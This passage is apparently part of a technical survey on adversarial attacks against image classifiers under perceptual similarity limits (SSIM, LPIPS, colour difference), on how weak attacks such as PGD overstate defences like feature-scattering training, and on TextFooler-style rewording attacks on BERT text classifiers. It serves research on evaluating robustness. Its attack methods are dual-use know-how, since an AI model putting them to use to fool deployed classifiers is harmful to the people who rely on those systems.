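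The two limits can exclude images that meet the original constraint. On CIFAR-10 Hameed and György set both $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ to 0.99 (they give no values for MNIST). A greyscale image that meets both limits has an SSIM of at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. But an image with $S_1 = 1$ and $S_2 = 0.985$ has an SSIM of 0.985 and fails the second limit. The attack therefore targets a smaller region than SSIM ≥ 0.98 and can miss adversarial images that an evaluator would have accepted.

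### Searching with multipliers

The attack combines the loss and the constraints in one expression, called a Lagrangian:

$$L(x', \lambda) = \ell(x') + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \lambda_i\, g_i(x', x).$$

Each multiplier $\lambda_i$ is a price for breaking constraint $i$. The attack minimises $L$ over the image and maximises it over the multipliers, repeating three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of $L$ for every pixel and take a small step that lowers $L$.
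2. Return any pixel value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest end of the range.
3. Raise $\lambda_i$ if the image breaks constraint $i$ and lower it if the image has room to spare, but never below zero.

The basic version starts from the unaltered image with all multipliers at zero, so at first it follows only the margin loss. When the image crosses a similarity limit, the matching multiplier starts to grow and pulls the image back. If the classifier is already wrong, the margin loss is zero and only this pull still moves the image. It may move the image back to where the classifier answers correctly, and the margin loss then pushes it toward misclassification again. Ideally, the image settles just beyond the point where the classifier errs and just inside the limits.

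Hameed and György run this loop inside the same nine-round search over $c$ that they use for ENet. Lowering $c$ gives the similarity limits more influence, but the search adjusts $c$ based only on whether the classifier erred, without checking the limits. It keeps the result with the highest similarity from all nine rounds.

The limits therefore guide the attack but do not guarantee that every image meets them. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, 0.65 per cent of the successful images had an SSIM below 0.7, even though both limits were 0.99. An evaluator who wants to enforce a threshold must still check each image at the end. Hameed and György also point out that the method may not find a solution even when one exists, because the overall problem is not convex.

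Their second version, SSIM_E, starts from the image that ENet produced and reuses ENet's final value of $c$. The classifier usually gets this image wrong already, so the margin loss starts at zero. If the multipliers also start at zero, the image doesn't change until a violated similarity limit raises one of them, and then it moves towards the original. If the classifier becomes correct again along the way, the margin loss pushes the image back towards misclassification. This process made ENet's almost unrecognisable MNIST 3 legible again while keeping it misclassified. SSIM_E needs a full ENet run first, and because it is a local search, its result depends on what ENet found.

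### Solving each step exactly

Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021), in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, limit the same two terms without multipliers to adjust. They replace the loss near the current image with a linear approximation, so the attack moves as far as possible in the direction of the gradient while staying within the permitted region, which combines the brightness interval with the ball described above. This is a convex problem, specifically a quadratically constrained quadratic program, that standard software can solve. On one MNIST digit, the structure limit constrained the attack about 145 times as strongly as the brightness limit, so they simplified the problem by keeping the average brightness fixed.

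The solution is exact only for the approximated loss, so the classifier may still label the resulting image correctly. If it does, the attack recomputes the gradient at that image and solves again. In the published pseudocode, each new round measures similarity from the latest image instead of the original. The structure limit therefore applies to each round separately, and over several rounds the image can drift further from the original than the stated limit.

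The software is slow on large photographs, and on some images it stopped short of an accurate solution and produced unusually low SSIM scores. A faster version replaces the software with a formula. A linear function on a ball always has its best point on the surface, so the attack starts at the centre and moves one radius in the direction of the gradient. Each round then takes about as much computation as a step of PGD, but the average brightness is no longer exactly fixed.

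### Returning to an LPIPS limit

The set of images within an LPIPS limit has no convenient shape, because a neural network computes the distance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* presents two attacks that still return images within a fixed maximum LPIPS distance.

Perceptual PGD keeps the two parts of ordinary PGD, a step and a return to the limit, but both are harder to compute under LPIPS. The best step depends on how strongly each pixel change disturbs the features inside the measuring network. If the matrix $J$ holds these sensitivities, the best direction is

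$$(J^\top J)^{-1}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L},$$

which favours changes that raise the classifier's loss and hardly register in the LPIPS features. Inverting the matrix would take too long, so the attack approximates the result with five rounds of a standard numerical method. If the image is then outside the limit, Newton's method moves it back, usually in two or three corrections.

The Lagrangian perceptual attack, LPA, maximises

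$$\mathcal{L}(x') - \lambda\,\max\left(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\right),$$

where $d$ is the LPIPS distance and ε its maximum. The penalty is zero anywhere inside the limit, so the attack can use all the distance it has. In Hameed and György's version, by contrast, a positive multiplier keeps pulling towards the original even after the image is back inside. LPA begins with λ = 0.01 and takes a full series of gradient steps. If the image ends up outside the limit, λ rises tenfold and the steps begin again, for five series in all. An image that is still outside at the end gets the same Newton correction as in perceptual PGD. Every image that either attack returns therefore meets the LPIPS limit, although the correction can also restore the right answer and turn a success into a failure.

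Fast-LPA, a variant that needs less computation, produces images for adversarial training. It raises λ steadily from 1 to 10 in a single run and skips the final correction, so some images exceed the limit. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* treats Fast-LPA as acceptable for training despite this, but not for evaluation.

The meaning of an LPIPS limit also depends on the network that measures the distance, which can be the classifier under attack or a separate network. The paper's evaluations use a separate one, an early image-recognition network called AlexNet, with a limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. They also leave out the weights that Zhang and colleagues fitted to human choices and use the plain Euclidean distance between the two images' features, so a limit of 0.5 in this version is not interchangeable with 0.5 on the standard LPIPS scale.

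### Choosing harmless pixels first

An attacker who can only submit images and read the classifier's confidence in each label cannot compute the classifier's gradient directly. Estimating it one pixel value at a time takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker can compute the gradient of SSIM without any queries, using the original image and the SSIM formula. *Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers* (Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues, 2019) therefore reverses the usual order. Its attack first chooses changes that lower SSIM only slightly, then checks whether they help to fool the classifier.

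At each step the attack ranks the pixels by how much changing them affects SSIM, keeps the 66 per cent that affect it least and picks 20 of these at random. It changes each by one brightness level out of 255. It then submits two images, one with these changes and one with the opposite changes, and keeps whichever brings the classifier closer to the wrong answer. If neither does, it draws new changes. After 20 unsuccessful draws, it accepts one anyway to avoid getting stuck. The pixels that affect SSIM least tend to lie on edges and textures, where noise is hard to see. Classifiers also rely heavily on these areas, so changing them is often effective.

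In Gragnaniello and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the attack stops and records a failure if SSIM drops below 0.95, without trying to repair the image or step back. To succeed, it must make the classifier over 90 per cent confident in the label it originally ranked least likely. A failed attack may have produced some other wrong label long before SSIM reached 0.95, so the recorded failures are not evidence that the classifier keeps the correct label at that threshold.

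### Minimising the distance instead of capping it

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, look for the misclassified image with the smallest visible colour change, without setting a limit. They observe that structure-based attacks have trouble with smooth areas such as sky, which have little texture to hide changes in. Some colour changes can still go unnoticed there. In one example, they add the same noise to a bright green patch, once in the green channel and once in the blue. The noise is visible only in the green channel, although every Lp distance is the same in both cases.

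The attack measures colour difference with CIEDE2000, an international standard formula that compares two colours by lightness, strength of colour and hue, with weights based on large studies of human vision. It calculates the difference at every pixel and combines the results as an L2 distance would. One version adds this total to a misclassification loss and searches for the right balance between the two, much as ENet does. On 1,000 photographs and an undefended classifier, its average colour difference was 68, compared with 114 for the L2 attack it was based on. Its L2 distance was a third higher and its largest pixel change nearly twice as large. Both attacks fooled the classifier every time.

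A faster version works on one goal at a time, so it doesn't need to balance them. It takes steps to mislead the classifier until the classifier is wrong, then steps to reduce the colour difference until the classifier is right again. The image crosses the classifier's boundary repeatedly, and the attack keeps the misclassified image with the smallest colour difference. This resembles best-iterate selection, except that the similarity measure also guides the search. As with other minimum-distance attacks, filtering the results afterwards does little harm as long as the filter uses the same measure as the attack, which in this case is colour difference.

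Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that finding the best balance between distance and misclassification takes a lot of computation, because it can differ by orders of magnitude between images and between classifiers. Their attack also minimises distance, but it treats misclassification as the constraint and applies the multiplier to that constraint. The multiplier grows while the classifier is right and shrinks while it is wrong, all within a single run. Without smoothing, it tends to jump to high values and distort the image unnecessarily, so each update keeps 90 per cent of the old value. On one MNIST digit, this smoothing cut the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. Rony and colleagues designed the method to work with many distances, including LPIPS, CIEDE2000 and one based on SSIM.

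### Blending existing attacks

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, go back to conventional attacks and learn how to mix them so that the result scores well on SSIM. Their pool contains ten attacks, PGD among them, and the option of leaving the image unchanged. At each stage every attack in the pool alters the current image, and DASH averages the outputs pixel by pixel, giving some attacks more weight than others. The blend then goes into the next stage, and the main experiments use three stages. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

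$$1.3\,p_y(x') + 1.0\,\left(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(x, x')\right),$$

where $p_y$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label, from 0 to 1.

This trade-off sets no minimum SSIM. A drop in SSIM from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.1 to the total, which a fall of about eight percentage points in the classifier's confidence cancels out. Unlike the margin loss, the first term keeps rewarding distortion after the classifier has gone wrong. Adding stages also lets the attack distort the image more. Against one defence on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, a single stage had an average success rate of 52 per cent and an average SSIM of 0.985, while two stages reached over 99 per cent with an SSIM of 0.946. Every image gets the same learned weights, so the attack does not correct individual images whose SSIM falls too low, and the average does not show how many images would fail a given threshold.

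An attack can always bring an altered image within an SSIM limit by blending it with the original, which has an SSIM of 1, and increasing the original's share until the result clears the threshold. Nafi and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that an attack cannot strictly clip an image to an SSIM limit, which is their reason for using a penalty. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* describes a similar correction for LPIPS that searches along the line between the two images. The blended image may no longer fool the classifier, in which case the attack has to continue searching from there.

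## Experiments that compare defences under a similarity threshold

Hameed and György tested PGD, ENet and their two SSIM attacks on four defended networks, one for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. For each attack, they plotted the success rate against the minimum SSIM required. The plots show how much an ordinary attack's success rate falls under a threshold, and how much of that loss an attack built around SSIM can recover.

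### One defended network on MNIST

The MNIST classifier was a small network with three convolutional layers. Hameed and György trained it on clean images mixed with PGD images at an L∞ limit of 0.3, then attacked it with PGD at the same limit. PGD succeeded on only 7 per cent of the test images. ENet succeeded on all of them, as did SSIM_E, the version of the SSIM attack that starts from ENet's result. The basic SSIM attack succeeded on almost all.

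Those rates are not directly comparable because only PGD had a distance limit, so it is more useful to compare how similar the images stayed to the originals. With a required SSIM of 0.8, ENet and both SSIM attacks still succeeded on more than 80 per cent of images, and the examples that Hameed and György print at that level are easy to read. PGD distorted the images more, even though it kept to its limit, and its best image reached an SSIM of only about 0.9.

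The same network therefore withstands PGD on 93 per cent of images, but withstands attack on fewer than 20 per cent when the attacker may make any change that keeps SSIM at 0.8 or above. The weakness of PGD probably explains little of this gap. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. They ran it on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained in much the same way. At an L∞ limit of 0.3, robust accuracy fell only from the reported 89.62 per cent to 88.50. Networks of this kind do resist small changes to every pixel, but the SSIM attacks beat them by making large changes in fewer places.

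SSIM was also useful for finding the worst images. The digits that scored lowest after ENet were unrecognisable, while the SSIM attack fooled the network on the same digits and left them legible. One of these is the 3 described earlier, which had an SSIM of 0.39 after ENet and 0.58 after SSIM_E. A threshold of 0.7 would reject both versions, although the second is still readable. No image from either SSIM attack scored below 0.5, so a threshold meant only to preserve the label would have to be lower on MNIST than the 0.7 that Hameed and György later used for CIFAR-10.

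### Three defences on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments compare three defences. "Madry" is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, here with seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255. "Free" is a form of adversarial training that avoids the extra computation of making adversarial images. "Feature" comes from Zhang and Wang's *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019). It also trains on altered images, but makes them by scattering the network's internal features, without using the labels. Zhang and Wang wanted to avoid label leaking, where the alterations contain clues to the correct label.

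Hameed and György downloaded the published Madry and Feature networks and trained Free from its published code. They attacked each network with 20-step PGD at four limits, using two losses. One was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on the probability the network gives to the correct label. The other was the margin loss, which the SSIM attack uses. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

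| Defence and attack loss | Clean | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, cross-entropy | 87.25 | 45.86 | 28.68 | 19.69 | 14.46 |
| Madry, margin | 87.25 | 47.01 | 30.22 | 20.41 | 14.53 |
| Free, cross-entropy | 86.05 | 47.04 | 27.52 | 15.63 | 8.39 |
| Free, margin | 86.05 | 47.23 | 28.31 | 16.24 | 8.70 |
| Feature, cross-entropy | 89.98 | 70.81 | 67.52 | 64.64 | 61.55 |
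| Feature, margin | 89.98 | 59.63 | 54.53 | 50.62 | 47.01 |

The accuracy of Madry and Free collapses once the limit exceeds the 8/255 used in training. Feature's accuracy seems to change little, and under cross-entropy it falls by only nine points when the limit grows by a factor of 2.5.

For Madry and Free, robust accuracy measured with the cross-entropy loss is within 1.6 points of that measured with the margin loss at every limit. For Feature, the two differ by 11 points at 8/255 and by more than 14 at 20/255. Attacks with either loss search the same set of permitted images, so PGD with cross-entropy must have missed adversarial images for at least a tenth of the test set, and the attack with the margin loss may have missed others.

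### Filtering at an SSIM of 0.7

Hameed and György had a different worry about the table, because many of the attacked images were badly damaged or looked like something else. Against Free at 20/255, PGD had changed pictures of aeroplanes and deer into what looked like a frog, a dog and a bird. They concluded that accuracy at the larger limits "does not represent the true robustness of these networks".

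To set a cut-off for screening out such images, they looked at randomly chosen attacks on Feature at 20/255 and judged that an SSIM of about 0.7 was enough to keep the class recognisable. They say the same holds more generally, but they ran no study with human judges.

With best-iterate selection over all 20 steps, requiring SSIM ≥ 0.7 reduced PGD's success rate only slightly. Selection mattered more at 0.8, where it raised the success rate by about 6 to 11 per cent compared with checking only the final image. An evaluator who filtered only PGD's final images at 0.8 would therefore have overestimated the robustness of all three defences.

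### Whether 0.7 catches images that changed class

These findings are hard to reconcile. If many images at 20/255 no longer show their original class, a threshold that catches them should cut the success rate sharply, but the rate barely moved. Either such images are rare, in which case accuracy at 20/255 is a fair measure after all, or they are common and most score above 0.7. It is unclear which is true, because Hameed and György don't count such images.

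Some of the answer is arithmetic. If no pixel moves by more than ε, the mean squared change is at most ε², and this puts a floor under the whole-image SSIM that Hameed and György use. Let $t$ be the smaller of two numbers: the original's average brightness and its standard deviation. Provided $t$ is at least ε, working through the two terms of SSIM gives

$$\mathrm{SSIM} \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{t^2 + (t-\varepsilon)^2 + 0.0001}.$$

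The floor applies to each colour channel separately, and therefore also to their average. For $t = 0.2$, an ordinary level of contrast for a CIFAR-10 photograph, it is about 0.89 at 20/255. No attacker could get such a picture below 0.7 within that limit, whatever it ended up showing. Only images with $t$ below about 0.13 can fail the threshold at all, which means pictures that are faint or very dark. At 8/255 the figure is about 0.05, so the threshold rejects next to nothing. (MNIST has no such floor. A digit is mostly black, its average brightness is usually below the limit of 0.3, and PGD's scores there can drop a long way.)

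However, low-contrast images may be the right ones to reject. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* compares attacked images of high and low contrast from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The low-contrast images came to look like another class at fairly small perturbation limits, while the high-contrast ones kept the look of their original class even at large limits. On CIFAR-10, some attacked images look partly changed at 16/255, and many have changed completely at 32/255.

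If that pattern is general, an SSIM threshold is strictest on the images most likely to have changed class, and the small drop in PGD's success means that few had. Hameed and György chose the frog, the dog and the bird to show images with low SSIM scores, so these came from the worst end of the range. On this reading, the threshold does roughly what they wanted, but they overstate their complaint about the table, because Madry and Free score badly at 20/255 mostly by misclassifying images that still show the original object.

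The evidence for this reading is thin because it consists of images that researchers inspected by eye. A threshold of 0.7 may also be too lenient for Madry and Free in particular, because gradient attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to add features of another class, which can make an aeroplane look like a frog. Hameed and György print their random examples for Feature, and a threshold that looks safe on those images may not be safe on Madry's or Free's.

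LPIPS is not obviously better. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* measured LPIPS distances for two groups of attacked CIFAR-10 images, one meant to contain changed classes and the other not. The distances did not separate the groups when computed with AlexNet, the usual choice, but separated them well when computed with an adversarially trained network. However, nobody had labelled the images. The "changed" group came from attacks on an adversarially trained network and the other group from attacks on an ordinary one, so LPIPS with the adversarially trained network may have been detecting which kind of network was attacked.

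### Attacks without a distance limit

Hameed and György then attacked the three CIFAR-10 defences with ENet, SSIM and SSIM_E, using 1,000 test images to save computation. Both SSIM attacks fooled all three networks on every image that the networks had originally classified correctly. ENet's success rate was below 100 per cent against Madry and Free, which surprised Hameed and György.

Against Feature, 4.5 per cent of ENet's successful images scored below 0.7, compared with 0.65 per cent for the SSIM attack. Feature classifies about 900 of 1,000 images correctly, so these shares are about 40 and 6 images. If an evaluator counts these images as failed attacks, Feature's robustness rises from zero to a few per cent under ENet and to less than one per cent under the SSIM attack. At this threshold, the defences all have too little robustness to be ranked.

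Differences appear only when the similarity requirement is much stricter. At an SSIM of 0.8, the SSIM attack's success rate against Feature was 10 points higher than ENet's. At 0.9 it was 20 points higher, a relative gain of almost 30 per cent, which implies success rates of roughly 70 per cent for ENet and 90 per cent for the SSIM attack. An evaluator who filtered ENet's images at 0.9 would report that Feature withstands the attack on about 30 per cent of images, but using the SSIM attack instead would reduce that to about 10 per cent.

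Some of the successful images have obvious artefacts, but these seldom make the class hard to recognise. Changes were visible even in images scoring 0.95 or more. Hameed and György's threshold of 0.7 therefore makes sense only as a check that an image still fits its label. An evaluator who wanted invisible changes would need a threshold extremely close to 1 or a different measure.

The lack of human labels is a more serious weakness than the sample size of 1,000. The experiment uses "SSIM above 0.7" as a proxy for "still shows the original object", but without labels we can't tell how often an image meets one condition but not the other. The sample is large enough to detect gaps of 10 or 20 points, especially since every attack used the same images, and is too small only for fine distinctions such as the exact size of the 0.65 per cent.

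### Where Feature's lead came from

Feature looked far stronger than the other defences under PGD but failed completely against ENet and the SSIM attacks. Hameed and György take this as a reason to use attacks based on perception. A simpler explanation is that PGD was a poor attack on Feature. An evaluator can test this without any similarity measure by running stronger attacks within the same 8/255 limit, as Croce and Hein did for all three defences. The table compares their results with the PGD figures above.

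| Attack at 8/255 | Madry | Free | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy (Hameed and György) | 45.86 | 47.04 | 70.81 |
| PGD, margin loss (Hameed and György) | 47.01 | 47.23 | 59.63 |
| PGD with automatic step size, cross-entropy | 44.75 | 43.66 | 64.42 |
| The same, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn | 44.28 | 41.64 | 37.29 |
| Minimum-distance attack | 44.75 | 43.44 | 38.48 |
| Random search without gradients | 53.10 | 51.95 | 59.12 |
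| AutoAttack (the four above combined) | 44.04 | 41.47 | 36.64 |
| Figure in the defence's own paper | 47.04 | 46.19 | 60.6 |

Under AutoAttack, Madry comes first, Free second and Feature last, which reverses the order under PGD with cross-entropy. The networks are the same or nearly the same, since Feature's clean accuracy is 89.98 per cent in both studies and that of the other two differs by about a tenth of a point between the studies.

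At a limit of 8/255, Feature leads Madry by 13.8 points under the stronger of the two PGD losses for each defence, but trails by 7.4 points under AutoAttack. The dataset, distance measure and limit are the same in both comparisons, so the strength of the attack accounts for the whole 21-point swing.

The table also shows that random search, which doesn't use the network's gradients, did better against Feature than PGD with automatic step size and cross-entropy. This is a classic warning sign, because an attack with less information should not do better unless the gradients are misleading.

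The row where Feature's accuracy drops sharply uses a different loss as well as a different target. Croce and Hein divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that a network can't weaken the attack just by making all its scores larger. With this loss but no target label, Feature's accuracy was still 48.96 per cent. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels separately reduced it to 37.29 per cent. The same change lowered Madry's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

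*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains why aiming helps. An attack on the margin is meant to raise the highest wrong score and lower the correct one. If the correct score has a much steeper slope, PGD follows that slope even where doing so also lowers the wrong score. In the paper's one-dimensional example, an image starts at 0 and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction. The combined slope leads to +2, where the classifier is still right, although there is an adversarial image in the other direction.

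Their remedy is to split the attack into two stages. For the first 20 of 100 steps it optimises only one of the two scores, alternating between them across restarts, and then it switches to the full margin. Feature's robust accuracy was 42.16 per cent under this attack. It had been 69.35 per cent under ordinary PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, so extra computation alone did not help. For a network with standard adversarial training, robust accuracy was 44.70 per cent under the split attack and 45.32 per cent under PGD.

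The likely cause is label smoothing, which Feature uses in training. Label smoothing spreads part of the training target evenly over the wrong labels instead of putting all of it on the correct one. Ma and colleagues suspect that this flattens the slopes of the wrong scores. They tested the idea on two networks and found that label smoothing made both harder for PGD to attack without making them more robust. When they added it to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32 to 51.15 per cent, while accuracy under the split attack barely changed (44.70 before, 44.54 after). On an undefended network, accuracy under PGD rose from 0 to 10.86 per cent, but the split attack still succeeded on every image.

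Every image within 8/255 of the original is also within the larger limits, so Feature's true robust accuracy cannot exceed 36.64 per cent at any of the four limits. All eight of its PGD figures in the earlier table are higher. The results don't show which defence is more robust at 20/255, because Madry's robust accuracy there is at most 14.46 per cent and Feature's could be higher.

A threshold of 0.7 would not have preserved Feature's lead at 8/255 either. Given the floor described earlier, an image changed by at most 8/255 fails the threshold only if it is almost flat or almost black, so nearly all of AutoAttack's successful images would pass. Filtering PGD's images also could not have revealed the problem, because PGD hadn't found the missing adversarial images.

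All three defences are now mainly of historical interest. In April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, placed them 79th, 83rd and 88th of 99 entries. The top entry's accuracy was 73.71 per cent.

### Choosing attacks that keep the label

A weak attack can also be mistaken for a successful filter. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* scores defences at 16/255 with two attacks that use no gradients, on the grounds that their changes don't resemble another object. This serves the same purpose as a similarity threshold, which is to avoid counting images that have changed class.

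Under these attacks, nine CIFAR-10 networks each scored 6.8 to 8.1 points higher than under a strong gradient attack. The best and worst networks kept their ranks, and no network moved by more than two places. These results alone don't show that class changes account for seven or eight points of every defence's failures, or that they affect all defences about equally.

Croce and Hein's figures make that conclusion unsafe. At 8/255, where the changes are too small to alter the label anyone would give an image, random search without gradients left Madry 9 points and Free 10 points above their AutoAttack results. A gap of seven or eight points at 16/255 could therefore come entirely from adversarial images that the gradient-free attacks missed. To separate the two causes, someone would have to count how many of the images on which only the gradient attack succeeded still show the original object.

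### Accuracy beside measured distortion

Jordan and colleagues instead kept every attacked image and reported the images' average LPIPS and SSIM next to the defence's accuracy. They wanted to know whether a stronger attack must also damage the images more.

They compared two kinds of change. Noise alters pixel values within an L∞ limit, as PGD does. Flow bends the image slightly, so that each pixel takes its value from a point a fraction of a pixel away, or a pixel or two at most. The network in the table is a CIFAR-10 classifier that they trained against both kinds together. (They publish the distortions multiplied by 1,000 for LPIPS and 100 for SSIM; the table converts them back.)

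| Noise limit | Flow limit in pixels | Accuracy | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | none | 36.09% | 0.0028 | 0.982 |
| none | 1.6 | 24.30% | 0.0050 | 0.964 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 | 22.81% | 0.0026 | 0.984 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 | 9.74% | 0.0041 | 0.973 |

Adding a little flow to the noise lowered the network's accuracy by 13 points and left the images slightly closer to the originals on both measures. A stronger attack therefore need not distort the images more, and two attacks with nearly the same average similarity can give very different estimates of the same defence's robustness. Jordan and colleagues report only averages, so we can't tell from the table how many images would fail a given threshold, but with averages this high, a threshold of 0.7 would probably have rejected very few.

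Which defence looks best also depends on the kind of change. Against noise, a network trained on noise alone kept 38.14 per cent accuracy, slightly more than the 36.71 per cent of a network trained on both noise and flow. Against flow, the noise-trained network fell to 14.02 per cent and the network trained on both fell to 24.30 per cent. Against the two combined, the noise-trained network scored 5.42 per cent and the other 9.74 per cent. A similarity threshold would not resolve this disagreement, because it limits the amount of change and not the kind.

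In another test, Jordan and colleagues removed the limits and let the attack minimise LPIPS directly against the noise-trained network. The attack fooled the network on every image, with an average SSIM above 0.96, although the same network had withstood noise within 8/255 on 38 per cent of images. Allowing flow as well as noise cut the average LPIPS by about a third.

### Training against LPIPS attacks

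If Lp-trained defences fail against perceptual attacks, the obvious response is to train on perceptual attacks. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* does this with Fast-LPA, the quick LPIPS attack from the previous section, and compares the result with ordinary adversarial training. One version of the new training measures LPIPS with the network being trained, and the other uses a separate AlexNet. The comparison on CIFAR-10 covers noise within L∞ and L2 limits, flow, and recolouring, which shifts the image's colours. "All four" means the share of images on which a network resisted all these attacks, and the last column shows accuracy against LPA, the strongest LPIPS attack, with a limit of 0.5. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

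| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Flow | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| LPIPS, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Here the choice of measure does change the ranking. L∞ training beats the LPIPS-trained networks by almost 19 points or more under an L∞ attack but comes last under LPA. The evaluators used AutoAttack for the L∞ and L2 columns, so a weak attack is a much less likely explanation than it was for Feature.

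*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* replaces the distance limit with a similarity limit, which admits bent and recoloured images that the distance limit excluded. This lowers reported robustness, whereas filtering, which adds a similarity limit to the distance limit, raises it. Every defence, including those trained for the similarity limit, scores lower than it does under the L∞ limit, and the best keeps 9.8 per cent accuracy.

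The last column somewhat favours the AlexNet version, because LPA also measures distance with AlexNet. Its lead over L∞ training against all four other attacks is better evidence, since it had trained on none of them. The version that used its own network for LPIPS has no such advantage and still beats both Lp-trained networks on LPA, though the absolute margin is small (2.1 per cent against 0.0 and 0.3).

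Perceptual training also lowers clean accuracy. The AlexNet version misclassifies 28 per cent of unaltered images, about twice as many as the L∞-trained network. The trade-off is similar on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes. Training with the network's own LPIPS gave 72.6 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 81.7 for L∞ training. Under the union of five attacks, accuracy was 32.5 per cent, compared with 0.5 for L∞ training and 12.3 for L2 training. LPA still reduced the perceptually trained network's accuracy to 2.4 per cent.

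## The same experiment on text classifiers

Requiring an SSIM of 0.7 hardly reduced PGD's success on CIFAR-10, but tighter similarity thresholds cut one text attack's success from 85 per cent or more to under 15 per cent. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) reported this in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, which tested attacks on programs that sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. The attacker rewords a text until the program picks the wrong category. As with images, some of these successes don't reveal a real error. For instance, if the attacker swaps "dreadful" for "delightful", the program is right to call the review favourable.

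### How TextFooler rewords a text

The attack was TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019). It is designed for an attacker who can only submit texts and read the classifier's confidence in each label. It first deletes each word in turn and records how far confidence in the correct label drops. It then targets words starting with those that matter most, skipping function words such as "the" and "when".

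For each target word, TextFooler uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together, to find up to 50 near-synonyms. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. After dropping candidates that are the wrong part of speech, the attack tries each remaining one in the text and compares the sentences before and after, using a network that turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers. It also drops candidates whose sentence similarity falls below a threshold. If any remaining candidate changes the classifier's prediction, the attack picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. The search is called "greedy" because it never undoes a swap.

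Jin and colleagues' paper gives a similarity threshold of 0.7 for words, but their released program used 0.5, according to comments in the code of TextAttack, a software library of text attacks. The program also left out a division by π in the sentence comparison, which made that threshold much stricter than its nominal value. In the published pseudocode, the sentence comparison starts from the already altered text, so permitted changes can add up, as they can in Pochimireddy and colleagues' image attack.

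### Thresholds from human ratings

Jin and colleagues checked their results with human judges, who gave original and altered sentences from film reviews the same label 92 per cent of the time and rated their similarity at 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues object to the similarity question because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning, and collected ten answers per text on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, averaged 3.28. In one review it had changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

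They then looked for thresholds at which the average answer would be at least 4, "agree". They showed people pairs of words, asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and chose a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9. With that fixed, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, had people rate 100 texts at each, and chose 0.98. This number can't be compared directly with TextFooler's threshold because they used a different network to measure sentence similarity. Finally, they added a grammar checker, which had found more errors after the attack than before in half of TextFooler's texts.

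The result is TFAdjusted, which uses the same search as TextFooler but applies the three stricter checks at every step. Its thresholds are much better grounded than the SSIM of 0.7 that Hameed and György chose by eye, though the ratings used to set them are noisy. At 0.98, an average of only 5.6 of the ten judges chose the most popular answer.

### Success before and after

The classifier in every case was BERT, then among the most accurate language models for such tasks. IMDB and Yelp contain long reviews, while MR contains single sentences from film reviews. In SNLI and MNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The last three columns show TFAdjusted's success rate with one check removed. All figures are percentages.

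| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word threshold | No sentence threshold | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 | 15.4 |

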